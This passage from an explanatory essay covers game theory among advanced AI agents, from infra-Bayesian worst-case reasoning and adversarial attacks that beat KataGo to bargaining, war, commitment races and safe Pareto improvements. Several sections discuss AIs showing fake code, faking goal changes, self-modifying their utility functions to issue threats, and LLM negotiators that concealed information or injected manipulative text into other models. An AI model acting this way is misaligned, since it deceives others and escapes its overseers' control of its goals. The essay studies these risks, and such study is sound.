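A pure worst-case rule ignores whatever the agent knows about the other agent. In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a compromise called *maxmin expected utility*. The agent holds a set of probability distributions instead of one, calculates each action's expected utility under every distribution, and chooses the action whose lowest expected utility is highest. They derived the rule from axioms much like those behind ordinary expected utility, but with a weaker independence condition and an added preference for hedging.

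Suppose you think the probability that the other hunter will cooperate is between 0.6 and 0.9. The worst expected payoff from cooperating is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, so you play safe. If the range is 0.8 to 0.95, the worst is 3.2 and you cooperate. A range of a single number gives ordinary expected utility, and a range from 0 to 1 gives the security level. The rule also explains why someone would toss a coin in matching pennies. A Bayesian with one forecast never strictly prefers to randomise, but a player who considers every forecast possible could lose a penny by showing heads, whereas tossing breaks even on average.

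*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, combines this kind of caution with learning. An ordinary Bayesian learner needs a grain of truth, meaning that its prior gives some probability to the true hypothesis, but an agent smaller than its world may be unable to represent that hypothesis. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of distributions, so it can describe part of the other agent's behaviour and leave the rest open. For example, a hypothesis might say that the rival shows heads in every even round and leave the odd rounds unspecified. A matcher who learned this would show heads in even rounds, toss a coin in odd rounds, and gain half a penny per round on average.

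Hypotheses can predict even less. In one class of models in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), a hypothesis recommends a single action in each situation. It implies only that the reward from that action, plus a number attached to the situation that follows, will average at least a certain amount. It makes no prediction about any other action.

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves bounds on such a learner's *regret*, its shortfall compared with what it could have guaranteed if it had known from the start which odds were possible. In the paper's simple setting, the learner chooses repeatedly among several options, and an imagined adversary picks the odds of each outcome from a set that depends on the option. A hypothesis can therefore be useful without being complete, as long as it is true.

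An agent that follows a worst-case rule can reverse its own plan when it learns something, a problem ordinary Bayesians do not face. Suppose a bag holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions, and someone draws one. If it is yellow, you win a prize. If not, you are told so and may bet on red or black for the same prize. Before the draw, the worst-case rule favours planning to bet on black, because you then win with either black or yellow, a guaranteed two-thirds chance. Planning to bet on red guarantees only a third, since there may be no yellow balls. But after you learn that the ball isn't yellow, the probability of black may be zero, while the probability of red is at least a third, so a naive worst-case reasoner switches to red.

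An agent that predictably drops its plans is easy to exploit. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by storing, with each distribution, what it implied for events that did not happen. If the bag has few black balls, it has many yellow ones, so the agent would probably have won the prize already by drawing yellow. When that chance is included, betting on black still wins with probability two thirds in the worst case, compared with one third for red, so the agent keeps to its plan.

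### Is worst-case reasoning too timid?

If the payoff for joint success in the stag hunt were 400 instead of 4, the security level would still be 3, and a player who cared only about guarantees would still hunt the hare. The rule also gives full weight to every possibility in the set, however absurd. Suppose one possibility is that a powerful stranger responds to the agent's action by ruining it. If this is in the set for every action, all actions have the same worst case and the rule gives no advice. If it is in the set for every action except hiding, the agent always hides.

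One reply is that the set doesn't have to contain everything conceivable. An infra-Bayesian agent can give prior weights to its hypotheses and apply worst-case reasoning only within each one. Suppose the stag hunt lasts 1,000 rounds. Under one hypothesis, the stranger will cooperate from round two onwards if you cooperate in round one. The other hypothesis leaves the stranger's behaviour open. Your plan is to cooperate in the first two rounds, keep cooperating until the stranger doesn't, and play safe after that. Under the first hypothesis you get at least 999 × 4 = 3,996, compared with 3,000 for playing safe throughout. Under the second, the worst outcome is two wasted rounds and a total of 2,994. The plan is worth trying if the first hypothesis has a weight above about 0.6 per cent.

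This answers the objection well where an agent can try cooperation at little risk, but much less well in a single encounter with everything at stake. There the agent has no rounds to spare for experiment, and the outcome depends on what was left out of the set. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) claims an advantage over standard learning methods in the worst case, which is what the approach optimises. Timidity shows up when the other agent turns out to be harmless or friendly.

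### How weak opponents beat a superhuman Go program

A Go program can be highly skilled without being guaranteed not to lose. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory and capture enemy stones. Both see the whole board, so neither needs to randomise, and in theory at least one player has a strategy that cannot lose. But the game has roughly 10¹⁷² possible states, too many for any computer to find that strategy. A program's *exploitability* is how much the best possible opponent could gain against it beyond the value of the game. A program that beats every professional may still be highly exploitable.

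Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such opponents. Their target was KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by playing against itself. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead. More *visits* per move mean a deeper search. The researchers trained an attacking program in repeated games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to anticipate replies, but it could not see the network's internal numbers.

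The first attacker was trained with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. When the researchers blocked premature passing, the same attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

So the researchers trained another adversary, using about 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The adversary played Go so badly that human amateurs could beat it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped only one move before it lost the ring. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer. He won more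 than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even beat the bot after giving it a head start of nine stones.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it recovered, winning 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a *transformer*, which can relate distant points directly. A newly trained ring attack succeeded against all three:

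| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 100% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

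Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones. The trick won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but worked less well against deeper search.

The transformer failed too, so the patch-based network cannot be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely cause. A program that practises only against itself meets an opponent with the same blind spots, so neither side exploits them. Training on examples helped only with cases very similar to them. Rings differ in size, in whether the stones inside them are alive, and in how many empty points each group has left, and KataGo did not learn the simple idea that covers them all, which a beginner can learn in a few minutes.

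With the defences in place, attacks took more effort and won less often, and defending against any fixed attack took little effort. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed the two types of network and cut the estimated chance of a successful ring attack from 70 to 24 per cent. However, they measured this on 24 games from the earlier research, not against a new attacker trained to beat the mixed network.

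All these win rates belong to programs from 2022 to 2024, and KataGo's training has continued since. The evidence from 2026 is more anecdotal. *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that in July the top-ranked professional Shin Jin-seo, given a two-stone head start, beat KataGo two games to one. He won the deciding game by solid territorial play after months of studying the program. He remarked that KataGo does not take desperate risks even when it is behind. One would expect this of a program trained on the assumption that its opponent will play as well as it does. Similarly, the matcher who flips a fair coin never profits from a rival's bad habits.

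In August, another leading professional, Ke Jie, claimed on a livestream that people can beat the best programs by deliberately playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He was boasting about a known weakness, and his claim did not come from a controlled test. However, in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, lists ring-shaped groups among the things Go programs still handle poorly.

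### Cooperating with strangers

Self-play can fail in the opposite way in cooperative games, because a partner may not know your habits. In the card game Hanabi, players work together to lay out coloured cards in numerical order. You can see everyone's cards except your own, and learn about yours only from a limited supply of hints. Good teams give their hints extra meanings. One team might use a hint about red cards to mean "play your newest card", while another uses a hint about blue. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) notes that agents trained with copies of themselves share such conventions, so they do well together but find it hard to work with anyone else.

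The number of possible conventions makes this worse. Hanabi's five colours can be rearranged in 120 ways, so if two teams each chose at random a code that gave every colour a different meaning, their codes would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching. One remedy is to shuffle the colours during training so that the agents cannot rely on an arbitrary code.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), which studies agents built on large language models, isolates the difficulty in a much smaller game. The original game, Tiny Hanabi, has only one best joint policy, worth 10 points, so two capable strangers could both work it out. The researchers changed the payoffs so that two conventions are equally good and the players also have a safe fallback. If a mismatch scored nothing and each stranger were equally likely to hold either convention, relying on a convention would earn 5 points on average.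 Any fallback worth more than 5 points would then be the better choice, although players who had trained together would never need it.

Researchers usually study physical teamwork in Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a cramped kitchen. Its conventions cover who fetches the onions and who steps aside. Most attempts to help agents work with strangers train them with a wider range of partners. *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents* (Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extended the game to kitchens with up to five cooks, some of them unfamiliar to the rest. Its agents balanced cooperation within the team and with the newcomers better than agents trained by self-play.

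*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trained agents with varied and deliberately imperfect partners, then had 40 people play one-minute games with the trained agents. The training helped, but human-AI teams still generally scored lower than all-AI teams. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in how well the participants knew the game.

Other agents try to work out what kind of partner they have. The method in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) groups possible partners by behaviour, prepares a good response to each group, and switches between responses during play as it infers the partner's intentions. This improved teamwork in Overcooked, but poorly chosen groups can combine partners who need different responses. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) deals with kitchens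 where the partner is sometimes out of sight, so the agent must also infer where the partner is and what it is doing. It reports gains in several games and in a study with people.

These methods help an agent work with unfamiliar partners, but the partners still come from the same narrow environment and share the same goal. Practising with many kinds of cooperative partner teaches an agent little about one that might only be pretending to cooperate.

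### Reasoning about one's own blind spots

KataGo could not work out why a weak player kept luring it into building rings, because it played each game with a fixed network and no memory of earlier defeats. A more general system could notice the pattern, study the lost games, and change its play before the next one. It could also train programs to beat it, and so find its weaknesses before an enemy did. In a kitchen with a stranger, it could recognise that its own habits were arbitrary and do whatever the stranger would find most obvious, or ask. None of the Go programs had these abilities, so their defeats are weak evidence that a superintelligence would lose in the same way.

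The KataGo results are better evidence that deeper search may not rescue a strong player from a blind spot, and that looking for one's own weaknesses may not find most of them. At ten million visits, KataGo took over an hour per move on good home hardware and still lost 72 per cent of 50 games, because much of that search relied on the same faulty judgement of rings. The nine rounds of attack and defence used 18 times as much computing power to find attacks as to learn to resist them. Yet a new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's total computing power, then won 81 per cent of games when the defender used 512 visits. It won only 4 per cent when the defender used 4,096, so deeper search did protect against that particular attack.

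A system that suspects it has blind spots, but doesn't know where, can still choose simpler situations. A Go player who is far ahead can give up a few points to settle every doubtful group, and a superintelligence might likewise prefer arrangements whose worst case it can calculate. It gives up some value each time it does this, usually against opponents who had no trick prepared.

Keeping a program's network secret does not reliably protect it. The attackers in these experiments needed a copy of KataGo to practise on, and Wang and colleagues' ring attacker won only 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had not trained against. But the Go expert on the team also beat Leela Zero when it was set to 100,000 visits per move. He did so without access to its network, because he understood the mistake that the programs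 shared.

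## Bargaining, threats and war between comparable agents

Two superintelligences of similar power may want the same territory, and neither may be able to absorb or reliably predict the other. They still have a reason not to fight, because war destroys some of what they want. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states go to war despite knowing this. He assumed that each state acts as a single rational agent, which is a strong assumption about governments but might fit a superintelligence better.

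### Why a peaceful deal should exist

Suppose A and B both claim a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and each side loses 0.1 whoever wins. A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore better for both than war.

In general, if A wins with probability *p* and war costs the two sides *c*ₐ and *c*ᵦ, both prefer any share for A between *p* − *c*ₐ and *p* + *c*ᵦ to war. This *bargaining range* is as wide as the two costs combined (unless it is cut off at 0 or 1), so it exists whenever war costs anything. A strong side gets a better deal, but strength alone gives it no reason to fight. The costs are measured relative to the value of the prize, so a war that wrecked a planet might cost 0.1 to an agent that wanted only that planet's metal, and almost nothing to one fighting for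 a galaxy.

Some prizes are hard to split. Suppose A and B each need at least 0.7 of the prize to build something and have no use for less. No division gives both enough, but a lottery that gives A the whole prize with probability 0.6 offers each side the same chance of winning it as war would, and avoids the losses from fighting. Fearon mentions that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. However, the loser can still fight after the draw. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, concludes that indivisible prizes do not explain war by themselves. A deal that both sides prefer to war still exists, but they cannot bind themselves to keep it.

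### Private information

Now suppose A thinks its chance of winning is 0.8, while B puts A's chance at 0.5. A expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from war and will accept nothing less. B expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so it will concede at most 0.6. No deal is acceptable to both. This happens whenever the gap between the two estimates, here 0.3, exceeds the combined losses from fighting, here 0.2.

Fearon argues that two perfectly rational agents with the same information would reach the same estimate of how a war between them would go. If they disagree, at least one must know something that the other does not, such as the range of a secret weapon. He argues that they don't simply share this information because each side has a motive to lie.

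Suppose B makes A a final offer on how to divide a prize worth 1. B does not know whether A is strong and would win a war with probability 0.8, or weak and would win with probability 0.5. A strong A will accept 0.7 or more, and a weak A will accept 0.4 or more. B can offer 0.7 and keep 0.3 for certain, or it can offer 0.4, keep 0.6 if A is weak, and fight if A is strong. Fighting a strong A leaves B with 0.1 on average, which is its 0.2 chance of winning the prize minus 0.1 lost in the fighting. If *s* is the probability that A is strong, the low offer brings B 0.6 − 0.5*s* on average, which is more than 0.3 whenever *s* is below 0.6. So B may rationally take up to a 60 per cent risk of war. A strong A cannot prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak A would make the same announcement to gain an extra 0.3.

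Proof might help where talk does not, but providing it can weaken a side's position or require it to fight. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russia underrated Japan's army. According to Fearon, the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its forces, and Japan would have made victory less likely by explaining how it planned to win. A small nation may even fight a war it expects to lose, because fighting is the only convincing way to show others that it is hard to subdue.

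More intelligence would help two superintelligences interpret the evidence they have, but it would not give either access to the other's secrets, and it might also make them better at lying.

### Deals that neither side can trust

Powell doubts that private information explains long wars. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and after a few years of fighting each side usually knows the other's strength and resolve fairly well. He also points out that Britain grew more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. In such cases, the two sides may know which deals they would both prefer to war but be unable to trust each other to keep them.

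The agents lack a *commitment*, a binding restriction on their own future choices that others can believe. States have no higher authority to enforce their promises, and two superintelligences might not have one either.

#### Striking first

A *pre-emptive* war starts when whoever attacks first gains a large advantage. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of later retaliation, which supports cooperation in many repeated games, does not deter either one because the victim would be dead.

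Suppose A and B dispute the original prize, and each again loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. A now wins with probability 0.65 if it attacks first and 0.55 if B does. A will accept peace only if it gets at least 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55, and B only if it gets at least 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35. The range of shares for A that both would accept shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to 0.55–0.65. If A's chances are instead 0.75 when it attacks first and 0.45 when B does, A needs at least 0.65 and B at least 0.45. These add up to more than the whole prize, so every peaceful split leaves at least one side with a reason to attack.

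Fearon thinks this extreme case is rare among states. Even in July 1914, when European leaders saw a great advantage in attacking first, their countries had been at peace for years with the same military technology. He believes that first-strike advantages mostly make other causes of war more dangerous by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept. These advantages might be larger between AI systems if one system could disable another within seconds by attacking its software. If a system had backups that its rival could not find, the rival would have less to gain by attacking, and both would be much safer.

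#### Striking before a rival grows

A *preventive* war starts because one side expects the other to become stronger. Suppose A and B must divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. A war in either year reduces each side's payoff by 0.2, and the winner takes everything from then on. A would win with probability 0.3 this year but 0.8 next year.

If B waits, war next year will be worth 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 to it, so A can demand the entire second prize. A can offer B at most the entire first prize now, so peace is worth at most 1 to B over the two years. If B attacks now, it expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2. B therefore attacks, although both would be better off if they agreed that B would get 0.7 of the prize each year. B would then get 1.4 instead of 1.2, and A would get 0.6 instead of the 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.4 it can expect from war. But B knows that A would do better to break the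 agreement next year.

In this example, A has no secrets from B, and B need not fear that A will ever attack. As Fearon stresses, a declining state fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. Powell shows that pre-emptive wars, preventive wars, and wars over things that bring future power, such as a strategic hill, share a mechanism: power shifts so far and so fast that the side about to gain cannot concede enough in advance to offset the shift. AI systems that could redesign themselves or double their computing power in months would be unusually exposed to this problem. If A could bind itself not to grow, or to keep compensating B after it had grown, B's motive to fight would disappear.

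Powell describes another motive for war, which doesn't require a shift in power. An agent that must stay armed forever to deter a rival may prefer to fight once and end the expense. If deterrence costs 0.01 a year and the agent hardly discounts the future, a century of it costs about 1, ten times the cost of war in the first example. This motive would be stronger for long-lived agents than for governments that rarely plan beyond the next election. Mutual disarmament would also avoid the expense, but only if each side could check that the other had disarmed.

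### Why superintelligences might avoid war

Both causes of war would weaken if agents could show each other how they make decisions. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) examines how much agents could cooperate if they could do this perfectly.

#### Programs that read each other

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players could each submit the program "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." With the payoffs used earlier, two copies of this program cooperate and get 3 each. If one player switched to any other program, the remaining copy would defect, and the player who switched would get at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair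 is a *program equilibrium*, and the players cooperate in a single round without a court to enforce their agreement.

The program is brittle, because one extra space in the other program's text makes it defect. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust version in 2019. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 1 per cent. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. When two such programs play each other, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one simulated program cooperates outright, which takes about a hundred steps on average. Each program above it in the chain copies that move, so both players cooperate. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program defects 99 per cent of the time. Mutual simulation works here because both players want their choices to match. In matching pennies, one player wants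 them to differ, so no such pair of programs could satisfy both.

#### Sharing secrets safely

Being able to prove their strength can be enough to make agents reveal it. Suppose A's chance of beating B is equally likely to be 50, 60, 70 or 80 per cent, and A can prove which. If A says nothing, B assumes the average, 65 per cent, so an A with an 80 per cent chance will speak up. B then takes silence to mean an average of 60 per cent, so an A with a 70 per cent chance speaks up too, and after that an A with a 60 per cent chance. B can then infer from silence that A's chance is only 50 per cent. Economists call this *unravelling*.

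Unravelling can fail if proving one's strength also reveals a weakness that the other side could exploit. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, one country's army has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors would learn which. Without an inspection, the other country would not risk a surprise attack, because it would lose more by guessing wrong than it would gain by guessing right. After an inspection, it would know where to attack. The first country may therefore refuse to be inspected, even if its army is strong and refusal leads to war.

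DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is *conditional disclosure*. Each agent uses a device that reveals the agent's secrets only if the other's device is bound to the same agreement, which includes a promise not to exploit the weak point. An agent that submits a different device learns nothing and faces punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with such devices can reach, in equilibrium, any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could expect under that punishment. This includes outcomes without wasteful conflict. The proof assumes that the devices work as described and that the agents can condition their actions on a shared source of randomness.

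Clifton suggests in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that each side could make the disclosure through a copy of itself. The two copies would inspect each other in isolation and send back only what the parties need to reach a deal. The two sides could also merge by jointly building a successor that pursues the terms of their treaty, so that neither would have to trust the other's later conduct.

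### Why transparency might not be enough

Clifton gives several reasons to doubt that capable AIs would always use these methods. An AI that took time to design a transparent successor could fall behind a rival that did not. AIs might also learn to start destructive conflicts before they learn to inspect each other. These problems mostly concern an early period, when several opaque systems are growing quickly and power would shift fastest. Another problem he raises could last indefinitely. Whether a vast civilisation would fight may depend on so many details that the only way to find out is to run a computationally demanding simulation of it.

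An AI could also show code other than the code it runs, for example by displaying a peaceful program on one computer while a different program controls its weapons from another. As Dai argued about mergers, a new system that both sides watch being built is easier to verify than one that already exists. Inspecting the weapons and every computer that could command them would help, but it would also show the inspector where to attack. Even if an AI shows the code it does run, that code may be as hard to interpret as today's neural networks. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) assumes that players can read each other's code exactly and leaves weaker assumptions to later work.

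Partial progress could even do harm. Clifton warns that an agent that gets better at making credible commitments may use that ability to make more threats. While agents are only partly transparent to each other, there may be a period when both can commit to carrying out a threat but neither can yet see what the other has committed to.

#### Different ideas of a fair deal

Even agents that are perfectly transparent to each other have to choose among the many deals that both prefer to war, a problem game theorists call *equilibrium selection*. Each agent's strategy may be sensible as part of some peaceful arrangement, but the agents may still clash if their strategies belong to different arrangements.

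Suppose A and B have 100 units of energy to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. A can use all 100, but B can use only 50. The *Nash bargaining solution* maximises the product of their gains, which gives them 50 each. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so A gets about 67 and B about 33, two thirds of their respective maximums. Both rules follow from reasonable-looking axioms. If A is bound to insist on Kalai–Smorodinsky and B on Nash, they demand about 117 units between them, and both get nothing. Neither is greedy by its own standard, and more intelligence would not obviously settle which standard is correct.

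#### Different starting beliefs

Agents may also begin with different prior probabilities, which creates a similar problem of *prior selection*. Suppose a threatener can bind itself to do 100 units of damage unless its target hands over 20 units, but the target can't check whether it has done so. The target should comply if it thinks the threat is more than 20 per cent likely to be real.

The threatener assumes that the target puts this chance at 50 per cent. It expects payment, so it commits itself to carrying out the threat if the target refuses. But the target puts the chance at 10 per cent and refuses, and the threatener's commitment forces it to do the damage. If both had known that the figure was 10 per cent, the threatener would not have made the threat, and if both had known that it was 50 per cent, the target would have paid. The damage happens only because they disagree, even though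 they may have seen the same evidence. Fearon's claim that rational agents with equal information agree holds only if they also start from the same prior.

Developers could try to agree on a common rule for forming such estimates before their systems meet. This is a much smaller task than building one joint system, though it would not help with AIs from different civilisations.

### Commitment races

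A *commitment race* is a contest to bind oneself before the other side does. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes how one might arise between agents that choose purely by expected consequences and attach no importance to who behaved badly in the past:

1. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in.
2. It will also give in to a credible threat, unless it expects that to invite more threats.
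3. Whoever binds itself first can therefore dictate terms to whoever learns of the commitment later.
4. Each agent then has a reason to bind itself early, before it has thought carefully or learned much about the other.
5. If two agents bind themselves in ignorance of each other, their commitments may be incompatible.

The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. If both do it at the same moment, they crash.

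Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units. Each can lock itself into demanding 60. If only one does so, the other accepts 40, and if neither does, they get 50 each. If both do, they fight and end up with 10 each. An AI that thinks the other is still uncommitted with probability *u* expects 60*u* + 10(1 − *u*) from locking in, and 50*u* + 40(1 − *u*) from waiting. Locking in is better when *u* is above 75 per cent. If each AI thinks the other is 80 per cent likely to be uncommitted, both lock in and end up with 10 each. Each would have preferred to think for longer, but the chance that the other is still uncommitted falls as time passes.

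Which agent commits first can depend on what each has worked out about the other, rather than on when each acts. If an AI works out by reasoning alone that a distant rival would have committed itself, it is in the same position as if it had received the news by radio. It might therefore try to commit before it has thought about the rival.

Kokotajlo argues that commitment races push agents to commit before they are wise enough to choose good commitments, so even a system clever enough to be dangerous might not see the disaster coming in time. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but he argues that AIs may differ because they could make devastating promises binding by changing their code, whereas people can rarely bind themselves so firmly. He adds that some AIs may have less to fear from retaliation. He is not certain, however, that commitment races are a big problem.

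An agent might protect itself by adopting a firm policy of never rewarding anyone who commits in order to exploit it. A rival that knew of the policy would gain nothing from such a commitment. But the rival may have committed earlier, expecting a more submissive opponent, and the policy then leads to war. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that each side avoid simulating the other until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and claimed only that the method might stop a small overlap between demands from escalating to disaster.

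The argument is strongest for agents that can bind themselves irreversibly and cannot check on each other in time. Commitments that allow for exceptions are safer. For example, an AI could demand 60 but specify that both sides move to another round of bargaining if their demands are incompatible. Clifton suggests a hierarchy of such fallbacks. The two sides would still have to recognise each other's fallback and agree on what it required.

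### Changing one's own goals to bargain better

An AI could also bind itself by changing what it wants. James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström argued in 2020 that an advanced AI might alter its utility function to become better at bargaining, making promises, and issuing or resisting threats.

In the previous example, an AI facing a demand for 60 does better to accept the remaining 40 than to fight, which is worth 10 to it. If it changes itself so that punishing such demands is worth an extra 35 to it, fighting is worth 45 and it will refuse. A rival that can see this change, and has not yet committed, will ask for less. The AI may then never have to fight, so adopting the new goal can leave it better off by its original standards. Omohundro's agent that learns to value revenge, described earlier, is a special case.

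Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström see this as a challenge to a strong version of the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. If more intelligent systems see more clearly which goals help in bargaining, their goals will depend partly on their intelligence. Systems under heavy competition might converge on nearly the same utility function. The argument holds only if other agents can at least partly see these goals, since a taste for revenge can't deter agents who don't know about it. An agent also has a reason to fake a change of goals if it can.

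These changes can make war worse when deterrence fails. Two AIs that have both learned to enjoy punishing each other may prefer war to any available split, leaving no bargaining range. Clifton considers it unlikely that an agent would lose nothing by going to war, but notes that spite and a taste for risk shrink the range of acceptable deals. Training might produce spite by accident if it selected the agents that scored best relative to their opponents, because an agent can raise its relative score by hurting its opponents.

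### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents that might fail to agree on a fair deal could try to make failure less destructive. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea for people who send representatives to play a game. For example, two parties heading for war over a territory could tell their representatives to hold a lottery instead, giving each side the same chance of winning the territory as it would have had in the war.

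An earlier version used *surrogate goals*. Oesterheld proposed these in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named them in a 2017 blog post, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. An AI with a surrogate goal takes a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds (Clifton's example), as seriously as a threat against what its owners value. If the AI is equally likely to give in to either threat, a threatener loses nothing by switching to the harmless one, and if bargaining then breaks down, the only result is some simulated clouds. This fails if the threatener suspects that the AI does not really care about clouds.

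#### Renegotiating after a clash

DiGiovanni and colleagues show how programs could achieve a similar result by renegotiating. In their example, two AI assistants are choosing a time for their employers to meet. The employers meet only if the assistants name the same slot, and get nothing otherwise:

| Slot that both name | First employer gets | Second employer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
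| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the first assistant always insists on slot 1 because it expects the second to yield, and the second insists on slot 2 for the same reason, so no meeting takes place. A *renegotiation program* keeps this stubborn strategy as its default but first checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If so, it works out what would happen if both followed their defaults. If the result would be wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Here both could propose slot 3, and each employer would get 1 instead of nothing. If the other program does not renegotiate, or proposes something else, each falls back on its default.

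DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about what players believe, each player weakly prefers some renegotiation program to its original one. The central assumption is that nobody will punish a player merely for being willing to renegotiate. They also prove that players can secure at least the lowest payoff they would get across all efficient outcomes, meaning those where neither player can do better without the other doing worse. In the scheduling game this payoff is 1 each, and the players can secure it without agreeing on whether slot 1 or slot 2 is fairer.

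That guarantee is weak when the prize can be split in any proportion. Giving everything to one agent is efficient, so the worst efficient payoff for the other is nothing. The guarantee therefore protects them only from outcomes worse than complete surrender. This would matter a great deal in a war that could destroy both sides, but not in the 100-unit example, where each still had 10 units after fighting. Agents may agree on something better, but the theorem does not guarantee it, and DiGiovanni and colleagues show that in some cases agents will fail to do so.

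#### Demanding more because failure costs less

Making conflict less damaging can also tempt agents to take more risks. Suppose a safe Pareto improvement raises what each AI gets after a clash of demands from 10 to 35. An AI that locks in a demand for 60 now expects 60*u* + 35(1 − *u*), so the value of *u* above which locking in beats waiting falls from three quarters to one third. AIs that would have clashed anyway clearly gain from the arrangement, but any additional clash it causes still wastes 30 of the 100 units.

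So the remedy works as intended only if each side makes the same demands it would have made without it, and each may want evidence of this before agreeing. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, argues that these improvements can reduce the harm from conflict without shifting bargaining power or requiring agreement about fairness. He also warns that AIs or their overseers might accidentally rule them out through earlier commitments. For example, a developer might, for good safety reasons, forbid its AI ever to change its goals, which would also prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal.

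Even finding an improvement can be difficult. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments that others can verify only after the event. They give efficient methods for deciding whether a safe Pareto improvement exists in some settings, but prove that in others the problem is *NP-hard*, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This result concerns the worst case, and some improvements, such as replacing a war with a lottery, are easy to think of.

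### Experiments with present AI systems

Experiments with language models offer limited evidence about whether capable negotiators find peaceful deals. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite an earlier study, published in 2017 by Mike Lewis and colleagues, in which an agent trained by trial and error to negotiate reached agreement with people less often than an agent trained to imitate human negotiators.

In 2025, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues described a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents that then negotiated with each other more than 180,000 times. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming value. Some agents concealed information or inserted text designed to manipulate the model on the other side. However, the agents were following human instructions in ordinary commercial disputes, and none of them could go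 to war if the talks failed.

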